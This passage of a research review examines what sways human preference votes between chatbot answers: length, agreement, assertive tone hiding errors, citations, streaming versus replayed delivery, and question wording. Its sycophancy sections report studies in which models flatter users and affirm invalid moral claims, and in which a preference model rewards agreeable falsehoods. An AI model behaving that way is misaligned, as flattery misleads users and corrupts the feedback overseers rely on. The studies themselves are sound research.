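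To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, Claude wrote a new weaker answer of about 1,300 words. Twelve lawyers returned to compare the new answers with the same excellent ones. In 300 matched judgments, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval: 11 to 41 points).

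A simple calculation splits the original advantage in two. Let Q be the advantage from everything except length, and L the advantage from being longer:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3 points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0 points. At equal length, the excellent answer should therefore win about 57% of the time. Length accounts for about two thirds of its original advantage.

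This calculation assumes that Q stayed the same, which is doubtful. The new answer had almost twice as many words, so it could cover more issues, and Yang and colleagues say they can't separate length from useful analysis. The lawyers also judged the original pair first every time, so something other than length may have changed between the two sessions.

A large difference in length didn't matter more than a small one in the original comparisons. The higher-quality answer won 64.0% of votes in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. This could mean that lawyers treat the longer answer as roughly more thorough, regardless of how much longer it is, or that the extra words contained only a few points that mattered.

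The lawyers' preference for longer answers and the online workers' dislike of them can both hold, because the answers were lengthened differently. GPT-4o stretched an existing answer, while Claude wrote a new one with more room, and this may explain the difference. Observational results are closer to the lawyers' choices. In PRISM, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* finds that answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, after controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position.

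Experiments on LLM judges also suggest that much of the preference for longer answers comes from their content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025), the judges favored longer answers because they contained more information.

There is very little human evidence on finer points of style. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) let people use sliders to adjust nine features of an answer, such as friendliness and complexity. Ten people made 162 usable choices about three questions, which is too few to show which styles people in general prefer.

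### Agreement with the user in existing votes

Agreement needs to be considered separately from length and style because its effect may depend on whose view the answer supports. A user who wants to hear that they handled an argument well has a personal stake in the answer, unlike a stranger paid to rate it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 attributes, then used a regression to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no attribute changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. These results are correlational, so they don't show that agreement itself caused people to choose an answer.

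For a direct comparison, Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a prompt for each in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with the user. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

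This experiment tests people's ability to spot a persuasive falsehood more than their liking for agreement. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable answer didn't flatter them. That answer was also the best of 4,096 attempts according to a preference model (another name for a reward model), which gave it an unfair advantage. The preference model used to train Claude 2 did worse on the hardest misconceptions, rating the agreeable answer above the helpful correction 45% of the time. When the correction gave no explanation, the model rated the agreeable answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

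Researchers at Meta later asked whether the agreement in winning answers was inappropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model find users' claims, judge whether each was valid, and score how much each answer agreed with it. Most pairs in Arena and Community Alignment tied on agreement. Among pairs that differed, the answer that agreed more won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

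Much of this may be harmless, since more agreeable answers tended to win when users made valid factual claims, which a good answer should agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the theory that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. But when Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer also won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. The same difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena users may be especially keen to hear that they are right, or the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

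### Random assignment to an agreeable model

Since 2025, several experiments have randomly assigned people to models that differ in how much they agree with them. In most, people rate one model, but in one study they choose between models, which comes closest to a preference label. In that study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o in random order. One version affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

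When asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of people chose the affirming one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Everyone who chose it preferred it to the neutral one, so it would probably have won at least 54.6% of votes if people had compared only those two. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognising people's strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

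Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a similar preference in ratings. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. In both experiments, people rated the replies that took their side about 9% higher for quality (0.64 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale). They were also 13% more willing to use the model again.

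However, in the live chats, the sycophantic model was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other model to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Neither was instructed to give balanced advice, so some of the difference in ratings could be a penalty for unfair criticism.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, make this explanation more plausible by including an ordinary model for comparison. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were told to be more agreeable, and one put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. Neither of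 the more agreeable versions did significantly better than the ordinary one.

The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version. So people may dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, but not want much more. With only about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small gain.

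This may also explain why people were evenly split on sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In that study, GPT-4o was told not to go over the top when rewriting answers, and the judges had no personal stake in questions such as whether modern art is lazy. In the later experiments, the model took a position on people's own views or behaviour, or on behaviour they imagined as their own. Reversing the verdict on someone's conduct is also a much bigger change than adding a few agreeable phrases.

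### Agreement or tone?

Naveed and Fain warn that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have objected to how the accuracy-first model disagreed. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that tone matters by itself. The researchers rewrote replies to people's dilemmas to sound more open to the other person's view, and checked that rewrites of human comments kept the same conclusion. Rewriting human comments this way raised preference by about 1.0 points on the study's scale, while rewriting model answers raised it by 0.2. The gains were at least as large when the reply said the person was in the wrong, and controlling for length hardly changed them. Model answers probably gained less because they already sounded receptive.

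Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people the same arguments from assistants that differed in warmth and in whether they tailored explanations to the person's background. The warm assistants added greetings, praise and emojis. The most persuasive assistant had a neutral tone and didn't tailor its explanations. The experiment measured persuasion, so people may still have liked the warm assistants more.

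People can notice that a model affirms them without thinking it biased. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues rated the affirming model as more validating, as intended. But when Cheng and colleagues asked for written impressions, people described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which 801 people were told that the reply came from either a person or an AI. The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement affected their belief that they were in the right. Flattery might be easier to spot beside a critical answer, but none of these experiments tested that with two answers that differed only in agreement.

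## How much does accuracy count in people's choices?

Accuracy can be the hidden reason why answers with some other attribute win more often. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs, longer answers won only because they were more often right. But accuracy can also go unrewarded, because a false statement loses an answer votes only if the reader realises it is false.

Studies that measure accuracy often find that it affects people's choices less than one might hope. People may be unable to tell which answer is right even when they try, they may be able to tell but not bother to check, or they may know about a mistake but care more about something else. Better-qualified raters would help if people can't tell, and more time or better tools would help if they don't check. If people care more about other things, developers need to measure accuracy separately.

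### Which errors lower an answer's score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed two groups of crowdworkers the same 900 answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by people. One group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, misreporting of information in the prompt, irrelevance, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The other group rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

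The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the errors with a Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreporting lowered it much less.

The regression gave no weight to four kinds of error, including harmful content, but these were also the rarest, so the result doesn't show that people tolerate them. In the usual form of the regression, the penalty would set the weight of an error found in 1% of answers to zero unless that error lowered the score by about a full point.

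The low weight on factual errors is harder to interpret, because the regression includes only the errors that the first group marked. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and that each error lowers the score by one point. If the group marks four answers and only two of them contain an error, the error rate is 50% among marked answers and 19% (18 of 96) among unmarked ones. The average scores of the two sets then differ by only 0.31 points, less than a third of the true effect.

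People also found it hard to judge facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with answers to a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression probably influenced their judgment of the facts.

### Confident answers hide mistakes

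In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
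|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate researchers did, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The complexity of an answer made little difference to how many errors they marked.

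The researchers' figures come from about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance. But the answers differed in more than tone, since cautious ones also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

Missing this many errors would be enough to make accuracy look unimportant. Suppose a voter who cares only about facts compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. The voter spots the error with probability d and otherwise picks at random, so the correct answer wins with probability

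d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

Dividing the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate gives a rough value for d. With that value, the correct answer would win 78% of votes against a cautious incorrect answer, 61% against an ordinary one, and 54% against an assertive one.

Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness ratings (0.68), but they can't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers came across as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF encourages assertiveness, because the two models differ in other ways too.

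### What Arena voters put up with

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied how errors in answers relate to ordinary votes. They compared 5,240 pairs of answers from Arena on 29 attributes. Twenty-one of these apply to any answer, such as clarity, friendliness, length and admitting limits. Five apply only to some prompts, such as supporting the user's stated opinion. The other three are the numbers of minor, moderate and severe errors. The researchers counted words to measure length and had GPT-4-Turbo assess everything else.

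For each attribute, a pair of answers scores +1 if answer A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are level. A regression like the one behind style control, but without terms for the models' strengths, then gives each attribute a weight. This Bayesian regression starts from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and revises that assumption using the votes. Li and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each type of prompt, such as advice or creative writing, and repeated the analysis with choices made by 32 language models.

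| Attribute on which one answer does better | Chance that people choose it, all else equal | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models. The comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo, though, because that model also identified the errors. People may have responded to errors that it missed. None of the other 31 models scored above 65.3% for severe errors, so people were not far behind the best of them.

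The 62.9% also has several possible explanations. One, by the formula above, is that voters care only about facts but notice about a quarter of severe errors. The starting assumption pulls every weight towards zero, so the true effects may be larger.

People's priorities depended on the task. Of the 29 attributes, people most favoured having fewer severe errors when the question was about knowledge. When users expressed an opinion, people most favoured answers that supported it.

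Admitting limits was among the three least favoured attributes in all nine groups of prompts ranked in the paper's main table. People may mainly dislike not getting an answer, rather than honesty about uncertainty, since answers that admit their limits often fail to provide what the user asked for. Refusal also counted more against an answer than any other error in Hosking and colleagues' regression, and substance, meaning achieving the person's goal, had the largest effect in HUMAINE.

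### Short correct answers against longer wrong ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled which answers contained errors by planting the errors themselves. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. The versions differed in length, factual errors and quality of English, and the researchers then checked and edited them. A group of 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons, and 20 "experts" judged 200 of them. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't necessarily specialists in the topics.

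The ratings below use the same scale as Arena.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Correct but with bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

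Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Their ratings imply that the longer answer with major errors would beat the short correct one 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time, but these ratings are less precise because they come from far fewer comparisons.

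Some crowdworkers may have clicked at random, which would shrink all the gaps between the answers' ratings but can't explain why the longer answer with major errors was rated higher than the short correct one. The short answer probably left out useful detail, so this isn't a preference for length alone.

Wu and Aji then asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers still rated short correct answers (963) about the same as short answers with major errors (955), while experts clearly distinguished between them. The question was only about accuracy, so this result is hard to explain by saying that crowdworkers cared more about something else.

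The crowdworkers could probably have spotted the errors, at least in the published example. The answer there recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Most adults could tell that this is bad advice if they read it carefully. The crowdworkers probably read too quickly or went by their overall impression. Current models rarely make mistakes this blatant, so voters today may more often be unable to spot the errors that remain.

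### Do people reward citations that don't support the claim?

Citations let readers check a claim without being experts. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web and cite their sources. Visitors wrote their own prompts, as in the original Arena. Answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. They counted how often the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant, and added these counts to a Bradley-Terry regression. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. At those weights, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

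Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway people. But their evidence is correlational, and an answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, so people may have liked the extra claims instead. A claim with an irrelevant citation can also still be true.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that citations themselves matter. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted its answers. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got random links from other participants' questions as citations. Citations increased trust, but five increased it no more than one did. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones.

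People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so people may have read the cited pages even less often. They trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations, but doubt may have made them check. The experiment measured trust in single answers, so we can't tell from it how many votes an answer would gain from a random citation.

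Researchers seem less easily impressed by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compare cited answers to scientific questions on a site that removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes with a regression that controlled for answer length, content and the models involved. A one standard deviation increase in the diversity of cited sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance.

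This doesn't mean that researchers dislike seeing more sources, because with diversity held fixed, a higher citation count mostly means repeated citations. The diversity measure rises with the number of different sources, but stays the same if an answer cites every source twice instead of once. *OmniScientist* (2025) doesn't separate citation count from diversity, which may be why it reports that literature reviews with more citations got higher preference scores.

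Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators. Some answers cited sources that were missing from the reference list, or listed sources that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. The annotators apparently looked at the references, but they could have spotted the mismatches without opening any source, so the result doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

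### What experts and fact-checking tools change

Checking facts takes time, and people often get it wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge only whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The workers could search the web, but they were right only 75.1% of the time. They rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that rate, checking two ten-sentence answers would take around 48 minutes, far longer than people would spend on an ordinary vote.

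The researchers also built an AI fact-checker and tested different ways of presenting its findings. They focused on 280 sentences for which its confidence was low. When people saw only its search results and quotations from sources, their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict produced no clear gain overall, because it helped people when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong.

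Later, when the same pool of workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. So people fail to tell what is true partly because they lack practice. But Jain and colleagues asked only about facts, so they don't show that better fact-checking would change which answer people prefer.

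In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of answers with the source material in front of them. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they chose the answer that an LLM judge had scored as more correct. Accuracy may count for more when the evidence is easy to see, but the test had no comparison group without the sources.

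Expert raters are an alternative, but their expertise can be narrow. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed cases where an LLM judge disagreed with them. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's as a reasonable alternative. Experts working near their speciality switched significantly more often than those working within it, who usually called the difference subjective. LLM judges also agreed more with the experts working near their speciality. High agreement with an LLM judge is therefore poor evidence that a rater has deep expertise.

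Experts may also apply different standards than crowdworkers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), where the task was to judge empathy rather than facts, crowdworkers gave higher ratings than experts and agreed with them only weakly. So when experts and crowdworkers choose different answers, we can't assume that the crowdworkers missed an error.

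### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations probably apply to some errors. The flute yoga example suggests that people don't read carefully, and the fact-checking results show that they often can't spot errors even when they try. People may also reasonably ignore some errors they notice. For example, one of Wu and Aji's minor errors is an invented meditation teacher, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether meditation helps with stress.

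An experiment could measure how much each explanation contributes. It would use pairs in which the incorrect answer has something people like, such as more detail. Otherwise, people who know about the error would have no reason to choose that answer. Wu and Aji's short correct answers and longer flawed ones would be suitable.

Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. One group votes as usual. Another gets time, search tools and extra pay to check the facts before voting. The last group sees which statements are wrong, with proof. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

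| Group | Votes for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Votes as usual | 42% |
| Checks the facts first | 55% |
| Sees which statements are wrong | 85% |

When people check the answers, the accurate one gains 13 points, which it normally loses because people don't check. It loses another 30 points because people can't find the errors even when they check. The remaining 15% of votes come from people who know about the errors and still prefer the more detailed answer.

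Pointing out errors can make people care more about accuracy than they normally would. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they asked people who had marked errors to give overall scores as well. For almost every kind of error, these scores were more closely related to the errors than scores from people who hadn't looked for any. To see how much pointing out any flaw changes the vote, researchers could show a fourth group a comment about a harmless one, such as a spelling mistake in the incorrect answer.

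## Does the way an answer is delivered change the vote?

How quickly an answer appears, whether it is on the left or the right, and how the question above it is worded can all affect a voter's choice. Comparing text attributes such as length, tone, citations and accuracy can't reveal these effects, because an answer's text is the same however it is presented.

*What Wins a Vote?* relates votes on the French site compar:IA to thirteen features of the answers, including length, bold text and variety of vocabulary. An answer whose vocabulary is one standard deviation more varied has 16.8% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. All thirteen features describe the text, so the regression can't detect an effect of delivery. An experiment on the same site found that delivery had a much larger effect.

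### A lottery between two ways of showing an answer

compar:IA is a French government site that works much like Arena, but visitors can also tag their votes with labels such as "complete" or "superficial". The paper *compar:IA* reports that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Answers normally stream, appearing on screen as the model writes them. The site's team expected faster answers to do better, because people might find them more fluent or reliable.

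Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this expectation in *Worth the Wait?*, using a feature that the site had added to save money. From March 2026, compar:IA stored models' answers to opening prompts. When the same model got the same prompt again, the site chose at random whether to generate a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The programmers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds and the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds, so a replay usually appeared in full while the other model was still writing.

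The site could replay an answer only if someone had already asked the same question, so comparing all replays with all fresh answers would be misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, and compared answers to the same prompt. For the same model and prompt, replays and fresh answers went to visitors with similar experience of the site, at similar times of day. Replays were only 1.3% longer than fresh answers.

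In 1,005 votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer cut its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval: about 17 to 34). A replayed answer would therefore win about 24% of otherwise even contests, which is equivalent to losing about 200 points on Arena's rating scale.

The delivery each visitor saw was chosen at random, so neither the visitor's taste nor the difficulty of the prompt can explain the gap. Ordinary votes couldn't have isolated the effect of delivery, because fast models may also be smaller and weaker, and their answers might lose even if nobody cared about speed.

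### The same words, streamed and replayed

A fresh answer can differ from a stored one even when the model and prompt are the same. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison keeps the wording the same but doesn't rely on the random draw, because the site could replay a text only after showing it fresh. The comparison that uses the random draw doesn't keep the wording the same, but it gives a similar estimate.

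When the site replayed the same text, voters were also 23.2 points less likely to tag it as complete, 12.2 points more likely to tag it as superficial, and 7.0 points more likely to tag it as incorrect.

The text can't have become less accurate between the two showings. A developer who took the tags literally might correct facts or add detail, even though the answer had lost votes because of how it appeared. A researcher who used the tags to measure accuracy could make a similar mistake. Answers tagged "incorrect" would tend to lose, so accuracy would seem to influence votes even where delivery had caused both the tag and the loss.

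The tags may still be sincere. Someone who skims a sudden block of text may miss half of it and believe it is incomplete. Or people may choose an answer first, then pick tags that justify the choice. Visitors attach the tags when they vote, so the data can't separate these possibilities. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be true before asking for an overall judgment.

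### Visible effort or easier reading?

One explanation for the penalty is the labor illusion, the finding that people value a service more when they can see it working. In earlier experiments, people using a simulated travel website valued the results more if they had watched the search in progress, even though the results were the same. A streamed answer may similarly seem to have taken more work than an instant one.

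Another explanation is that streaming makes an answer easier to follow. People may pay attention to text that appears gradually but skim an answer that appears all at once, or take it for a stock reply.

The votes fit two explanations: streaming suggests effort, or it helps people read. To separate them, Chen and colleagues propose showing readers the same answer either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst, and telling half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. Telling readers this should weaken streaming's effect if it helps by suggesting effort, but should make little difference if it helps people read.

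They also checked several other ways the result could have come about.

| Possible explanation | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Stored answers were out of date | Without prompts that depend on the date, the penalty was 24.7 points |
| One popular prompt produced the result | Without the prompt that drew the most votes, the penalty was 24.3 points |
| Replays look bad only beside an answer that is still streaming | Replays also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays, though the drop was smaller (1.4 points instead of 3.0) |
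| People prefer whichever answer finishes last | Among streamed answers, the slower one didn't win more often |
| Replays changed how many people voted | The share of conversations without a vote changed by only 0.3 points |

The penalty may be larger or smaller for other prompts. The site could replay answers only to repeated prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers studied. The estimated penalty was larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), but a separate test showed no clear trend with length.

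### Slower streaming earns no credit

Chen and colleagues also studied whether slower streamed answers do better or worse, using 80,205 decisive votes between two streamed answers. They defined slowness as the extra time beyond what was usual for the same model, month and amount of text, because longer answers and more reasoning take more time.

Slowness could still depend on the content, because some kinds of text may take longer to write. Another estimate of the effect therefore used only delays from busy servers. If a model was answering other visitors slowly that day, its answer to a given visitor was probably slow too, for reasons unrelated to the question.

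When server load doubled the time an answer took, its chance of winning changed by about −2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to +1.4. The interval rules out a large benefit from slowness but not a modest penalty. The estimated penalty was about 4.6 points per doubling when the analysis didn't account for which model was on the left.

The result weakens one explanation for why slower answers did better in Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, namely that users took a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

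Slowness did affect whether people kept asking questions. On compar:IA, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Across 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free ChatGPT service, slow replies also made people less likely to continue. However, when the analysis was limited to delays caused by busy servers, the effect was clear for GPT-3.5 models but not for GPT-4-class ones.

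Votes can't show the downside of delay when both answers are slow, because the delay doesn't favour either one. Follow-up questions are only an indirect measure of satisfaction, since people also stop asking when they have what they need.

### When a pause looks like thought

A laboratory experiment found that people can respond well to a delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to an assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word, then streamed the rest at the same pace for everyone. Participants used it for three writing or advice tasks and rated its answers on seven-point scales.

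| Wait before the first word | Thoughtfulness |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 |

The thoughtfulness rating rose by about a third of a standard deviation when the wait went from 2 to 9 seconds. Usefulness also rose, from 6.19 to 6.44, but its rating at 20 seconds didn't differ clearly from either. The wait had no clear effect on the other five ratings, including clarity and trustworthiness. With seven ratings tested, the usefulness result could easily be chance, and the thoughtfulness result is only somewhat stronger.

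Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference. The length of the wait didn't measurably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers.

This is compatible with the compar:IA results because the delays were different. Tan and colleagues delayed the start and kept the streaming pace fixed. Replays on compar:IA removed the streaming, and busy servers could slow any part of the answer. People may see a pause before the first word as a sign of thought but give no credit for slow writing. They may also call an answer more thoughtful without preferring it to another, and participants in the laboratory experiment didn't have to choose between two answers.

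Delay can also hurt ratings. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people found slower agents less competent and less engaging, and were less willing to talk to them again. A pause may feel more awkward in a conversation than when waiting for a written draft.

### Left or right, first or second

On compar:IA, an answer's position on the screen affects the vote much less than the way the answer is delivered. In *What Wins a Vote?*, the left answer won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes. In the lottery data, the left answer won 50% of the time when both answers were fresh and 49% when both were replays.

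Position may still affect some people's votes when the total splits evenly between left and right, because equal numbers of people favouring each side would cancel out.

Paid annotators slightly favoured the second answer in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, choosing it in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The second answer may have made a stronger impression because annotators read it last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

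The same annotators had scored each answer separately just before choosing. The second answer got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, almost the same gap as in their choices. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but the order could have influenced the scores too. The labels aren't enough to separate these explanations because nobody showed annotators the same pairs in both orders.

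Randomly choosing which answer appears on the left prevents position from favouring any model, but position still affects votes. If 10% of voters always pick the left answer and the rest choose model A 70% of the time, A wins 68% of votes (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50%). The ranking stays fair, but the gap between the models looks smaller than it is.

A ranking formula can correct for position as well. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) extended the Bradley-Terry model with factors that should not affect the choice, such as position on the screen. The extended model ranked items more accurately on real crowdsourced data. Arena likewise corrects for votes that favour the left answer.

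### The wording of the question

People may also choose differently depending on what the instructions ask them to judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People chose which of two short drives they preferred.

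When people compare two drives, one may earn more points along the way while the other shows better decisions. The researchers changed only the question to encourage people to judge by one standard or the other. Choices moved in the intended direction, but the shift was statistically significant only for some standards and game settings. Training people to use a standard had a stronger effect, but in a follow-up, people trained on one of the standards didn't apply it to a new task.

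In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated material under two wordings meant to be equivalent. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across two such pairs of questions, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

About 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more between equivalent wordings. This is hard to reconcile with the average shift, which would normally require many more people to change their ratings by that much. The survey is therefore better evidence that wording can affect ratings than of how large the effect is. Neither experiment measured how often rewording a question changes which of two chatbot answers people choose.

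### What evaluators can control

The simplest way to keep delivery from affecting a comparison is to show both answers in the same way. *Copilot Arena*, which collects programmers' choices between two code suggestions, waits until both are ready before showing either. It also randomises which suggestion goes on top. But programmers then have to wait for the slower model, and the longer they waited, the less likely they were to choose either suggestion. A chat site could instead stream both answers at the same readable pace.

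If a leaderboard is meant to rank whole services, showing every answer at the same speed would hide a difference that users care about. In that case, evaluators could leave the speeds as they are and report both the votes and how often people ask follow-up questions.

Evaluators can measure how much delivery matters by varying it at random in a small share of comparisons. They can test the wording of the question the same way, as long as each version goes to a random group of people.

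They should also record the exact question, each answer's position, when its first and last words appeared, and whether it was replayed from storage. Without these records, a difference in delivery can be mistaken for a difference in quality. Suppose a site replays one model's answers in 20% of that model's votes, always against fresh answers. If replaying an answer lowers its win rate by 25.8 points, a model that should win half its votes would win only about 45%.

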